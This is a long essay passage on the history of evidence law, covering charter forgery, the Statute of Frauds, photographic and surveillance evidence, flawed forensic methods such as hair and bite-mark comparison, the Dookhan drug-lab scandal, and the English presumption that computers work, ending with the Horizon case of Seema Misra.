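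Mabillon's most important rule was to judge all these features together and never condemn a charter for one fault, since an honest clerk can misspell a name or get a year wrong. By this rule, red-brown wax alone would not have proved the Westminster charters forged, but the wax, the ruled lines, the misplaced g and the upside-down seals together would have. Papebroch read the book and wrote to Mabillon that he was persuaded. The method depends on having many genuine charters, so it is least reliable for the earliest centuries, from which few survive.

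### The Statute of Frauds

In 1677 Parliament dealt with the opposite problem, false testimony about what people had said. In *Cole v Mordaunt*, a case from the previous year, an old man had left £3,000 to charity in a written will. After he died, his young widow produced nine witnesses who swore that on his deathbed he had left his property to her instead. Most were lying, and she had put them up to it.

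A defendant had little protection against false witnesses. If Ralph paid two men to swear that Agnes had promised to sell him a field, Agnes could not deny it on oath, because the parties to a case could not testify. Under the Statute of Frauds, Ralph could not enforce such a promise unless Agnes had signed a written note of it. He would now have to forge her signature, which was harder than paying witnesses and left a document for the court to examine. The statute also required a signed note for promises to pay another person's debt and for agreements that would take more than a year to carry out. Sales of goods for £10 or more needed one too, unless the buyer had paid something or taken some of the goods. A will that left land needed at least three witnesses.

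Critics complained that the law also protected people who broke real promises. Suppose that in 1680 Agnes and Ralph shake hands at the market on the sale of her mare for £12, in front of many witnesses. The next day Ralph finds a cheaper horse and backs out. If he has paid no deposit and not taken the mare, Agnes loses, even if the judge believes all her witnesses. Judges in the Court of Chancery made exceptions for land, for example when a buyer had already moved in with the seller's agreement, reasoning that a law against fraud should not be used to commit it. These exceptions let spoken evidence back in and caused much legal argument.

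In 1885 the judge James Fitzjames Stephen and the jurist Frederick Pollock wrote that the writing requirement for sales of goods mostly let people break promises they had not properly put in writing. The original reason for the rule had largely gone by then, because parties to a lawsuit had been able to testify since 1851. Parliament repealed most of the contract rules in 1954 but kept the one on promises to pay another person's debt. In 2003 the House of Lords applied that rule to Actionstrength, a labour supplier that said a factory owner had promised, over the phone or in person, to see it paid. The court held that the company could not enforce the promise without writing, even if the promise was real.

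The evidence against the statute is one-sided. Law reports are full of honest people who lost because they had no signed note, but liars who decided not to sue for the same reason don't appear in them, so nobody can say how many false claims the law prevented.

### Who could keep a safe copy

By this time English judges cared less about how an old document looked than about where it had been kept. They accepted a deed more than thirty years old without proof of its signatures if it came from proper custody, such as the strongbox of the family that owned the land. This rule is sensible when the keeper has no reason to cheat. But Breamore's forgery came from Breamore's own archive, and Christchurch copied its forgeries into its own register. A copy in the king's treasury was better evidence because neither side controlled it.

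Such copies cost money, and small owners paid proportionately more for them. According to the figures in Phillips, someone in Tudor England recording a sale of land worth £20 a year paid about £2 for the writ and £3 for leave to settle, together a quarter of the land's annual value. Land worth ten shillings a year was exempt from the first fee, but the second was still 6s 8d, or two thirds of its annual value. Lawyers and travel were extra. A small buyer would usually have relied on a sealed charter kept at home, where it was at risk from fire, damp and interference by relatives.

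Serfs were worse off in a dispute with their lord, because the main record of their holdings and duties was the roll of the lord's own court, which his steward kept. In the revolt of 1381, peasants in many parts of England broke into manor houses and burned the rolls.

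## Photographs: admitted on a witness's word, then on their own

Photographs came into American courts partly to expose forged documents. In *Luco v. United States* (1859), a dispute over a land grant, lawyers gave the Supreme Court photographs of seals and signatures to compare, and the judges concluded that the grant was a forgery. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010) notes that nobody challenged the photographs. By the 1880s, though, American judges had decided that a photograph could only illustrate what a sworn witness had seen. They held this view until cameras began to record events that nobody had seen.

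### Early praise and early doubts

In the 1840s William Henry Fox Talbot, one of photography's inventors, published a picture of some ornate china. He wrote that if a thief took the pieces, the picture's "mute testimony" might help to convict him, but he left it to lawyers to say what a judge would make of it. The essayist Oliver Wendell Holmes was more confident. He wrote in 1861 that nobody could falsify a stereograph, a pair of pictures that a viewer sees as one scene in depth, because any retouching would stand out. A retoucher would have had to make matching changes to both pictures, much as a forger had to alter both halves of a chirograph, but the protection was weaker because one person usually held both pictures.

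*The Legal Relations of Photographs*, an article of January 1869 signed only "J. A. J.", defended the use of photographs as evidence. Opponents had called them hearsay, a second-hand report that courts usually refuse to hear. In the fight over Sylvia Ann Howland's $2 million estate, one lawyer dismissed them as "hearsay of the sun". J. A. J. replied that courts reject hearsay because a witness may repeat somebody's words wrongly, whereas a photograph exactly records what reached the camera. This answers only half of the objection, because courts also reject hearsay on the grounds that nobody can cross-examine the original speaker, and the same problem applies to a camera.

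His best example was a missing heir. If a stranger claims the estate, witnesses must compare him with a face they last saw years ago, and a photograph of the heir would not have faded as their memories had. He admitted that the photograph might show an uncharacteristic expression. He also assumed that somebody would first prove it genuine, which is the difficult part. He imagined "photographic batteries" in city streets, recording rioters' faces for use in court.

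Some judges were almost as enthusiastic. In 1882 Georgia's chief justice, James Jackson, approved the use of a photograph of a murdered man's slashed throat, writing that he could not conceive of a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun" (quoted by the legal historian Mnookin in *Photographs furnish evidence*). But a New York court had pointed out in 1871 that a photograph's accuracy depended on the lens, the angle, the plate, the focus and the photographer's skill. In 1877 the Supreme Court of Texas held that photographic copies of disputed documents were second-best evidence, to be used only when the originals were unavailable.

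### The ghosts of William Mumler

A few months after J. A. J.'s article, Justice Dowling, a New York magistrate, spent seven days hearing a fraud case against William Mumler to decide whether it should go further. Mumler sold portraits in which a pale figure appeared beside the sitter, and he said the figures were spirits of the dead. Almost every photographer in the city thought the portraits were fakes.

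Dowling had refused to order the seizure of Mumler's equipment, so the prosecution could not show how he worked. Instead, according to Hull's *New York Correspondence*, a letter to a photographic journal that year, it set out to prove that ordinary means could produce the same pictures and that a person watching closely would not notice the trick. The photographer Oscar Mason fooled at least half a dozen people, one of whom understood photography, even though they all knew a trick was coming and watched everything from the cleaning of the glass to the developing of the negative. Abraham Bogardus did the same to the showman P. T. Barnum. One of Mason's methods was to fix a tiny transparent picture to a stick and hide it inside the camera, so that its image fell on the plate with the sitter's.

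The prosecution also had evidence about Mumler's own pictures. The American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler* reports that the same "ghost" appeared in portraits from Boston and New York and turned out to be a living person.

The defence relied on satisfied customers and a prominent former judge who was a spiritualist. One man swore that the woman behind his chair was his late wife, although Hull says the witness saw the likeness only after a believer pointed it out. The same witness had looked into Mumler's methods and found no trick. Mason's demonstrations had already removed most of the value of such testimony. If observers would see nothing suspicious whether the photographer was honest or cheating, their seeing nothing is almost no evidence either way.

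Dowling released Mumler, saying he believed there had been trickery but the prosecution had not proved its case. Hull was furious, and argued that courts hang murderers without knowing which hand held the weapon. He was probably right that there was enough evidence to send the case on, though he was not neutral, since he had gone with Mason and Bogardus to try to catch Mumler out. The strongest evidence was the "ghost" who was a living person. Mason's tricks showed only that somebody could have faked the portraits, and a lawyer who tells a court that a video could be a deepfake likewise hasn't shown that it is one.

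The defence cost Mumler $3,000, and his reputation never recovered. In National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*, the art historian Michael Leja credits him with making people consider that photographs could be fraudulent.

### The compromise

In 1886 the *Albany Law Journal* reprinted "The Photograph as a False Witness", an article that explained how a photographer could mislead people through his choice of lens, framing or plate. It warned that "the liar may use the sun as a tool". Litigants were also hiring photographic experts to contradict each other, which damaged the photograph's reputation for certainty, according to Thurston's *Hearsay of the Sun*.

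Around this time, American judges adopted a rule that a witness had to vouch for a photograph before a jury could see it. Suppose that in 1890 Agnes wants to show a jury a photograph of her broken gate. She has to call someone who saw the gate, and that witness describes it under oath and swears that the photograph is a fair and accurate picture of what he saw. Ralph's lawyer can cross-examine him about both the gate and the photograph. The jurors then see the photograph as part of his testimony, and if they think he is lying, they have no reason to rely on it. Mnookin explains in *Photographic Evidence* that the witness need not be the photographer and that anyone familiar with the subject will do.

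The English judge Willes had supplied the theory in an 1864 bigamy trial, where the prosecution used a photograph to identify the accused woman's first husband. He told the jury that the photograph was only a visible form of the image in the witnesses' minds. By the mid-1890s, English courts required a witness to vouch for a photograph. John Henry Wigmore put the rule most strongly in his 1904 treatise, writing that a picture is "simply nothing" as evidence unless some person vouches for it. In Canada's *R. v. Bannister* (1936), the judges thought it immaterial who had developed the photographs of a burned body, because two doctors could swear that the photographs were accurate.

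Mnookin's 1998 article *The Image of Truth* is the standard history of this rule, and Cheng draws three reasons for it from her account. Judges feared that a picture that seemed beyond dispute would take the decision away from the jury. They also disliked evidence that proved itself, because common-law trials relied on witnesses who could answer questions. Finally, they already had a rule for maps and diagrams, which lawyers had long used to help jurors follow a description. Treating the photograph as another diagram let judges admit it without deciding how far to trust the camera.

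Carter gives more weight than Mnookin to the fear of doctored pictures. The dates support Mnookin's account of where the idea came from, since Willes was already comparing photographs to memory in 1864, five years before the Mumler hearing. Carter is more persuasive about why judges in the 1880s turned the comparison into a firm requirement.

The rule offered some protection against fakes. In the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic* printed composite pictures of scandals, made with actors and stock photographs, as genuine. An honest witness who had been in the room would not have sworn to one of them. The rule could not stop a dishonest witness from vouching for a fake, but he could have lied without a photograph too.

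The doctrine was much worse at describing how people use photographs. If the picture of Agnes's gate also showed Ralph's glove on the ground, which the witness never noticed, a strict reading would give the glove no weight because it was not part of what he saw. Yet no juror would ignore it. Siegel (2011), in *The Similitude of the Wound*, writes that lawyers, juries and many judges treated photographs as independent proof regardless of the doctrine. Cheng thinks the doctrine had things backwards, since people usually believed the witness because of the photograph.

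### Cameras with nobody behind them

X-rays were an early difficulty because nobody could look at a bone inside a living leg and swear that the plate matched it. A court that wanted to use an X-ray had to trust the apparatus.

Sound recordings raised the same problem more gradually. In 1906 the Michigan Supreme Court approved letting a jury hear a phonograph recording of trains near a hotel, in a case where witnesses could describe how the recording was made. Later, magnetic tape made it easy to cut and rejoin a conversation. In *United States v. McKeever* (1958) a federal judge in New York listed seven things that the party offering a recording had to show, including that the machine worked, that the operator was competent, that nobody had added or deleted anything, and who was speaking. Most of the list concerned the equipment and the custody of the tape, and very little depended on anyone's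 memory of the conversation.

Some courts tried to stretch the illustration rule to cover automatic cameras. In *State v. Tatum*, a 1961 forgery case in Washington State, a shop had used a machine that photographed each cheque together with the person cashing it. The employee did not remember the customer and could confirm only that the background was the shop, but the court accepted the picture.

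Once shops and banks left cameras running around the clock, there was often no employee who had seen what they recorded. A film of a burglary at three in the morning might be the best evidence of who did it, but under the illustration rule no jury could see it. Courts therefore developed the silent witness rule, which lets a recording serve as evidence of what it shows, without an eyewitness, if the proponent proves that a reliable process produced it. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) allows this proof through evidence that describes the process and shows that it gives an accurate result.

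### A fight in the Minnehaha County Jail

The South Dakota Supreme Court's *State of South Dakota v. Aaron Dustin Reeves* (2021) concerns a trial in which prosecutors used both rules. In December 2017 Reeves, an inmate, hit another inmate, Daniel Clapper, on the head, then fought with an officer and spat blood in the face of a sergeant, Kurt Schaunaman. Officers used a handheld camcorder to film themselves restraining Reeves. Schaunaman, who had been there, swore that this video was fair and accurate, and the defence did not object.

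The attack on Clapper was harder to prove with video. A fixed camera had recorded it, but neither Clapper nor anyone else who saw it testified. The prosecution called Corporal Kevin Keegan, who had investigated the attack and knew about it only from other people and the footage. Reeves objected that Keegan could not say whether the video was accurate, because he had not been there.

Keegan's testimony covered the system instead of the event:

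- The jail had many cameras, which recorded day and night without sound, and he described where they were.
- The footage went to a secure server that only supervisors could open.
- He had found the recording there himself and copied it to the disc that the jury would see.

The trial judge found that nobody had altered the video and let the jury watch it. The jury convicted Reeves on all counts, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling. Some states use a fixed checklist for such recordings, similar to the one in *McKeever*. South Dakota chose a looser test, under which the proponent must show enough for jurors to reasonably conclude that the video is what he says it is. Remaining doubts about storage or copying affect how much weight the jury gives it, and the opponent can raise them in cross-examination.

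Very little of this proof was technical. The finding that the video was unaltered depended on who had access to the server, and nobody had to test the cameras or examine the file. Unlike the king's treasury, the jail was not a neutral keeper, since its officers were witnesses against Reeves. That mattered less in a case about a fight between two inmates than it would have if Reeves had accused the officers of beating him.

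Courts have since accepted witnesses with less direct knowledge of the recording. *Authentication of Surveillance Video by Lay Witness Under Silent Witness Doctrine*, by Hoffee and Berman, describes a 2024 Maryland appeal in which the witness was a shop employee who had neither downloaded the video nor watched it. The judges let him testify that the system was reliable and that nobody could have altered the recording. In a 2025 case against Michael Geist, the South Dakota Supreme Court unanimously approved prosecutors' use of a police video technician to introduce body-camera footage. The officer who wore the camera was away on a military assignment, according to the South Dakota Attorney General's Office. The rule was devised for events that nobody saw, but it now also covers events whose witness is absent from court. Geist's lawyers could not question the officer about what happened outside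 the frame.

### Whether synthetic recordings bring back the earlier rule

Cheng argues that if fakes become free and undetectable, Wigmore will have been right after all. Courts never abandoned the illustration rule for recordings that a witness can vouch for, so they would not have to return to it in those cases. Prosecutors used it for the camcorder video at Reeves's trial in 2019.

When forgery is easy, a recording adds less to an honest witness's testimony. She can say whether a video matches what she remembers, but she cannot vouch for details she never noticed, such as Ralph's glove by the gate. When altering a photograph took skill and time, jurors could reasonably trust those details anyway. If anybody can add a glove in a few seconds, jurors should be much more careful. The old doctrine, which gave no credit to anything the witness had not seen, is then fairly good advice. Vouching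 of the kind in *Tatum* loses the most value, because a forger who swaps one face for another can leave the real shop in the background.

If courts went back to requiring a witness to vouch for a recording, they would have to exclude any recording that had none. The prosecution would have lost its video of the attack on Clapper, even though better face-swapping software had not made the jail's server any easier to break into. If supervisors hardly ever tamper with footage, such a video is still strong evidence, and much stronger than one from the phone of somebody with a grudge against Reeves.

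Cheng's prediction fits recordings that come from the parties much better than recordings from a system that neither side controls. For the second kind, courts are more likely to keep the silent witness rule and ask harder questions about custody. This is sensible because trust in a recording is partly trust in the people who design, run and maintain the device, as the Cardiff University essay points out, and a court can question some of those people. The shop employee in Maryland would be a poor witness for this, since a person who has never seen the file can say little about whether somebody replaced it.

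A strict return to vouching would also hurt people who were alone when something happened to them. An inmate who says that guards beat him may have no witness except the guards, who would be unlikely to vouch for a video that proved him right. The silent witness rule gives him a way to show a jury the footage, if the jail has kept it.

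## Forensic methods found unsound, and the convictions that rested on them

In 1692 a court at Salem, Massachusetts, convicted people of witchcraft partly on spectral evidence, testimony that the accused person's spirit had appeared to the witness and hurt her. Nobody else could see the spirit, so nobody could check the testimony. Bridget Bishop was the first person hanged, on 10 June. By early October leading ministers were arguing that the Devil could take the shape of an innocent person, and the governor closed the court later that month, after nineteen hangings. A new court met in January 1693, gave spectral evidence no weight, and convicted only three of the fifty or so people it tried. In 1711 the legislature reversed the convictions of people whose families had petitioned, and paid compensation, but it did not clear Bishop by name until 2001.

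### How comparisons got into court

American courts admitted fingerprint, bite mark and hair comparisons before anyone had measured how often examiners were wrong. In 1911 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld Thomas Jennings's murder conviction, which relied on prints he had left in wet paint. The judges pointed to the experts' confidence and the use of fingerprints in Britain. In 1975 a California appeal court accepted dentists' testimony matching Walter Marx's teeth to marks on a dead woman's nose. The dentists considered these marks unusually clear. Courts elsewhere then cited the decision when they admitted much fainter marks in skin, although nobody had tested dentists on bites of known origin.

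The usual legal test made it easy to admit bite-mark comparison as evidence. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), a method had to be generally accepted in its own field, and the people who accepted bite-mark comparison were mostly dentists who practised it.

The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. It told trial judges to decide whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and fitted the facts of the case. They were to consider whether the method had been tested, peer-reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards controlling its use, and how widely scientists accepted it. Many states later adopted this approach.

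Few judges used the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert ruling, which requires judges to check that expert testimony is reliable, against prosecutors' experts. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled that fingerprint examiners could not tell jurors that two prints matched, because nobody knew the examiners' error rate. Two months later he reversed his ruling. In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, over the Madrid train bombings after its examiners matched him to a print from the case. Spanish police then traced the print to someone else.

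### Bullets and hair

For decades FBI chemists compared bullets by measuring traces of elements such as antimony and arsenic in the lead. If a bullet from a body matched a suspect's cartridges, an examiner might testify that they probably came from the same box. A National Research Council committee reported in 2004 that the chemical measurements were sound but did not support that conclusion. One batch of molten lead could yield anything from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets, so thousands of people might own matching ones. The FBI stopped the tests in September 2005. It had run them in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s and said that fewer than a fifth of the results had been presented to a jury.

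Hair comparison failed in a similar way. An examiner compared two hairs under a microscope and judged whether they looked alike, but nobody knew how many other people's hair would look the same. At Santae Tribble's murder trial in Washington, the prosecutor suggested that there was one chance in ten million that a hair in a stocking mask came from someone else. In 2012, after Tribble had spent 28 years in prison, DNA tests showed that one of the mask's thirteen hairs came from a dog and none came from him.

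That year the FBI and the Justice Department began a review of old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*, the reviewers identified nearly 3,000 cases from before 2000 and had reviewed over 500 by April 2015. In 268 of these, an examiner's testimony had helped incriminate a defendant at trial, and 257 of those transcripts contained erroneous statements. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports errors in the testimony or written reports of 26 of the 28 examiners. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports errors in 33 of those cases.

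The reviewers looked for statements that went beyond the science. According to Wisconsin Watch (2017), some examiners said or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, and others attached a probability to the match. Others still cited the number of hairs they had examined over the years as if it showed they were right.

The 96 per cent figure measures overstatement, not the share of matches that were wrong, let alone the share of defendants who were innocent. The best figure for wrong matches comes from a 2002 FBI study, which used DNA to test 80 hairs that examiners had matched to someone and found that nine, or 11 per cent, came from a different person. Even that figure depends on how often the police had already found the right suspect, just as the share of false videos depends on how often accusers lie.

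### What the scientists found

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 National Research Council report ordered by Congress, concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It called the courts "utterly ineffective" in addressing the problem. The committee reviewed existing research and ran no tests of its own.

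Seven years later the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists, evaluated individual methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), which drew on more than 2,000 papers. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, PCAST required black-box studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true origin only the researchers know. It rejected experience, certificates and professional consensus as substitutes.

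| Method | False matches in the tests PCAST accepted | Rate could be as high as | PCAST's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI study | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 | Valid |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 | Valid |
| Firearm marks | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 | Short of the standard, with only one suitable study |
| Bite marks | No suitable study; usually above 1 in 10 in weaker ones | Unknown | Far from valid |
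| Matching a print to one particular shoe | No suitable study | Unknown | Not valid |

PCAST accepted DNA analysis of samples from one or two people. For more complex mixtures, it rejected examiners' own interpretation and accepted software only within narrow limits. Examiners shown supposed bite marks could not agree on whether human teeth had made them.

If examiners wrongly match 1 in 66 bullets from different guns, a match has a likelihood ratio of at most 66, the number by which a juror should multiply the odds. A juror who started at odds of 1 to 4 that the bullet came from Ralph's gun should end up at most about 94 per cent sure. If bite-mark comparison had a false-match rate of one in ten, a match would take a juror who started at the same odds to at most 71 per cent.

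These rates leave out comparisons that examiners called inconclusive. In the firearms study, they made up about a third of the comparisons between different guns. Counting them as correct lowers the rate to about 1 in 99, and counting them as errors raises it to more than 1 in 3. Neither seems right, because an examiner who admits that he cannot tell does no harm to a defendant, but letting examiners skip the hard questions makes them look better than they are.

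### The practitioners' answer

Prosecutors objected strongly to the report. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 chief prosecutors, wrote to President Obama disputing its logic. The National Association of Attorneys General reminds readers on its website that the report does not bind any prosecutor or court.

Defenders of these methods have some good arguments. A test's average error rate may not apply to a careful examiner working on a clear print, particularly if a colleague checks the result. Weak evidence is also still evidence. A match with a ratio of 66 should move a juror far more than watching a witness's face, which had a ratio of about 1.15, and nobody proposes to stop jurors from watching witnesses. It would be odd to exclude a bullet match if jurors were also told the error rate.

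Examiners also did some of the work the critics had asked for. PCAST itself praised the FBI for its fingerprint studies. A later and larger FBI-backed test of firearms examiners, published in 2023, found false matches in about 1 in 150 comparisons of bullets and 1 in 107 of cartridge cases. Examiners could answer "inconclusive", so people still disagree about how to count those answers. But firearms comparison is much better supported than it was in 2009.

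The arguments are much weaker for bite marks. The basic claim that skin records teeth accurately enough to identify anyone is in doubt, and a second dentist examining the same bruise cannot resolve that. Checks by colleagues are also less independent than they sound. Several examiners wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, including an expert the court had appointed for him.

### A sound test and a dishonest analyst

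Chemical tests for cocaine and heroin are reliable, but two chemists in Massachusetts state laboratories ruined tens of thousands of results. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017) describes how one of them, Annie Dookhan, grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few, and reported results for all of them. She also turned some negative samples positive. She reported results far faster than any colleague, and her supervisors dismissed warnings about her. Police found that she might have affected more than 40,000 cases. She could not say which results were genuine, so no defendant could prove that their own result was false.

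The court therefore presumed misconduct in every case where she had signed the certificate before the defendant's plea or trial. A defendant who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that he would have gone to trial if he had known.

Sonja Farak, a chemist at the Amherst laboratory, took the drugs she was supposed to test. Marx (2019) writes in *CPCS v. AG* that by 2009 she had used up most of the laboratory's methamphetamine standard and moved on to police samples, including ones assigned to other chemists. Marx represented the people seeking dismissals, but the court agreed with his side that two state prosecutors had hidden evidence of how long her drug use had gone on.

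### Finality against correction

Courts have good reasons not to reopen finished cases. Witnesses die and exhibits disappear, so a retrial after thirty years may be less accurate than the first trial. Victims' families want an end to the case, and so do some defendants. The Massachusetts judges refused to throw out all the convictions in Dookhan's cases partly because people who had not asked for a new trial might not want to face one.

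A wrong conviction keeps doing harm after the prison sentence ends. Few if any of the defendants in Dookhan's cases were still in prison for their drug convictions by 2017, but the court listed what else they could lose, including public housing, jobs, student aid and the right to stay in the country. Laboratory evidence also affects people who never go to trial. A man told that the state chemist found cocaine in his bag will often plead guilty, even if he thinks it was something else.

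District attorney Michael O'Keefe said that "we're not dealing with actual innocence here", according to WBUR (2017), because most defendants had admitted guilt. He was probably right that most had been carrying drugs. But a guilty plea made in response to a false certificate does little to support the certificate, and since Dookhan had turned negative samples positive, some pleas may well have been false.

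### Three remedies

The hair review was the most careful remedy and one of the slowest. Reviewers had to find and read each old transcript, and they were still working through the cases in 2017. The Justice Department agreed to offer DNA tests and not to raise procedural objections in federal cases, but most of the convictions were in state courts, which the agreement did not bind.

In 2013 the Texas legislature created a new way to challenge convictions. Article 11.073 allows relief if new or changed science would probably have prevented the conviction. Two years earlier, the state's highest criminal court had refused Neal Robbins a new trial after the medical examiner's office withdrew its finding that a child had been suffocated and called the cause of death undetermined. The judges reasoned that "undetermined" did not prove the earlier testimony false. Robbins applied under the new law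 within days and won in 2014, but argument over the ruling went on until 2016, when one judge wrote that relief had come "five years too late" (Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, 2016).

The Texas Defender Service (2026), which represents prisoners, counted 91 applications decided up to February 2026 under a law meant to get changed science in front of a judge. The court granted 17 and rejected at least 37 on procedural grounds without considering the science. It granted none of the 35 from people sentenced to death, who have usually appealed before and so face stricter rules. Eleven of the first 15 successful applications involved DNA evidence. These figures come from a brief for a prisoner, and a refusal is not necessarily a mistake. Still, rejecting at least 37 applications without considering the science is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose.

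Massachusetts first asked defendants to come forward. In September 2016 prosecutors sent about 21,000 letters to people whose drugs Dookhan had tested. The envelope carried the name of a claims company in Philadelphia, and the letter did not mention the right to a free lawyer. The Spanish version translated "vacated" with a word for moving out of a building. Nearly 5,800 letters came back undelivered. By late October defendants had filed twenty motions.

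In January 2017 the court shifted the burden to prosecutors, ordering them to drop every case that they would not or could not retry, and promised lawyers to poor defendants in the rest. Three months later the court dismissed 21,587 cases, close to nine in ten of those on the lists, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017). In Boston, the Suffolk County District Attorney's Office was keeping 117 cases, all against people with long records of violence or weapons offences, according to its *DA Conley to Focus Resources Only On Most Serious Cases, Defendants* (2017). In October 2018 the court ordered the outright dismissal of Farak's cases, where prosecutors had also misbehaved. WBUR's *More Than 24,000 Tainted Drug Convictions Tossed In Mass* (2019) gives the final count.

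| Remedy | Who had to act | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair review | Reviewers, one transcript at a time | Over 500 of nearly 3,000 cases reviewed | 2012 to April 2015 |
| Texas Article 11.073 | The prisoner | 17 of 91 applications granted | September 2013 to February 2026 |
| Dookhan letters | The defendant | 20 motions after about 21,000 letters | Under two months |
| Dookhan dismissals | Prosecutors, under a court order | 21,587 cases dismissed | Three months from the order, nearly five years from her confession |
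| Farak dismissals | The court | 16,449 cases dismissed | Nearly six years from her arrest to the ruling |

The numbers depended mostly on who had to act first. Salem's families had the same trouble in 1711, when nobody cleared Bridget Bishop because nobody had petitioned for her. Mass dismissal suited the drug cases because a signature on a certificate identified them, the drug test was usually essential to the charge, and most sentences were over. It would be a reckless way to handle murder convictions in which a hair was one piece of evidence among several. Those need individual review, but the state could do the searching and pay for the lawyers. (Britain's Parliament went further and quashed the Post Office convictions by statute.)

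### What courts still admit

Firearms comparison is still routine in American trials, though some judges stop examiners from claiming certainty. Given the newer studies, that is a reasonable compromise. Bite-mark testimony is now rare in new trials, but the decisions that allowed it still stand in most states, and so do some old convictions. In 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from Charles McCrory, whom an Alabama jury had convicted of murder in 1985 partly on the testimony of a dentist who later withdrew his opinion.

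Texas banned testimony obtained through hypnosis in 2023, but only for later trials. Charles Flores is on death row there after an investigator hypnotized a witness and she changed her recollection. The Supreme Court rejected his appeal in June 2026, as Ashby reports in *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate’s hypnosis appeal* (2026).

The most contested method is the diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome. Doctors used to teach that bleeding around the brain, bleeding behind the eyes and brain swelling together showed that someone had violently shaken a child. Later research found that illness, accidental falls and other causes could produce the same signs. The American Academy of Pediatrics still defends the diagnosis, now called abusive head trauma, when doctors have ruled out the alternatives, so it would be too strong to call the whole diagnosis discredited. In November 2025 New Jersey's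 Supreme Court kept out testimony that shaking alone had caused such injuries, but courts in most other states still allow it.

Precedent keeps these methods in use because it is easier for a judge to admit them than to exclude them. A trial judge who admits bite-mark evidence can cite fifty years of rulings, and an appeal court will seldom overturn her. If she excludes it, she has to explain why all those judges were wrong, usually after hearing from a defence lawyer who can't afford a statistician. An old ruling also gains authority each time another court cites it, even if nobody has looked at the evidence since.

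Longer checklists may not help much. English judges have had a list of 26 reliability factors for expert evidence since 2023. Hilborne reports in *Similar miscarriage of justice to Sally Clark case "could still occur"* (2026) that the barrister Charles Feeny and the scientific consultant Carolina Stamboulid argue that judges and lawyers may lack the technical knowledge to apply it. Clark went to prison in 1999 after a jury convicted her of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was one in 73 million. He multiplied the chance of one cot death, one in 8,543, by itself, as if the deaths were independent, although brothers share genes and a home. Clark lost her first appeal and won her second in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results pointing to a natural death.

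People convicted on shaken-baby evidence are getting very different results from one court to the next. In Georgia, a judge ordered a new trial for Danyel Smith in July 2026. WSB-TV's *Father granted bond after new trial ordered in alleged shaken baby death* (2026) reports that he got bond in September, after more than 23 years in prison, while prosecutors appeal. Texas prosecutors dropped a similar charge against Chandler Horak that month after talking to a forensic expert and the medical examiner. A Texas jury convicted Robert Roberson in 2003 of murdering his two-year-old daughter. He came within days of execution in October 2025 before the state's highest criminal court sent his case back for another look. KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing* reports that his lawyers were still asking for hearing dates on 4 December 2026.

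## Computer records: who must show that the machine worked

From the mid-1980s until April 2000, an English prosecutor who wanted to rely on a computer printout had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that the computer was working, and a defendant who disagrees has had to find some evidence of a fault. The change came just as the Post Office was installing Horizon, the accounting system whose figures it used to prosecute hundreds of its branch managers.

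### Why Parliament dropped the old test

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document could be used as evidence of the facts in it only if two conditions were met. According to the text in the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), there had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking the document was inaccurate because the computer had been misused, and the computer had to have been working properly at the time, apart from faults that could not have affected the contents.

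The test could be easy to pass. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, a store detective had checked the till rolls and found no sale of the goods in the defendant's bag. The House of Lords accepted her word that the tills had been working, without requiring a computer expert. The test could also waste time on irrelevant faults. In a drink-driving case that reached the Lords in 1997, the defence argued that a breath reading was inadmissible because the machine's clock was more than an hour wrong. A lower court had agreed, but the Lords reversed its decision.

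That year the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or came from people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did nothing to catch. It also noted that a person holding a printout from someone else's computer often could not say how well the machine had worked. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, and courts returned to an old common-law presumption that machines are working properly. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the record has to prove that it was working.

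Stephen Mason, a barrister who has edited a leading English textbook on electronic evidence, argues that the Commission generalised from simple devices such as breath testers. A breath tester measures one thing. It also checks itself against a sample of known strength before and after each driver's test and prints the results, so a fault tends to appear on the same slip as the reading. Horizon connected thousands of branches to a central system that engineers kept changing. It could work correctly in one branch and fail in another, and a wrong balance looked exactly like a right one on the screen. Mason's point undermines the Commission's assumption that errors are usually obvious, which is roughly true of a till but not of a large network.

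### The missing money at West Byfleet

Seema Misra took over the post office at West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. Managers had to cover any shortfall, and for a while she did so with takings from her shop. In January 2008 auditors counted the cash and found about £74,000 less than the balance recorded in Horizon. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, charged her with theft and false accounting. She denied theft but admitted false accounting, because she had signed off balances that she knew did not match the cash.

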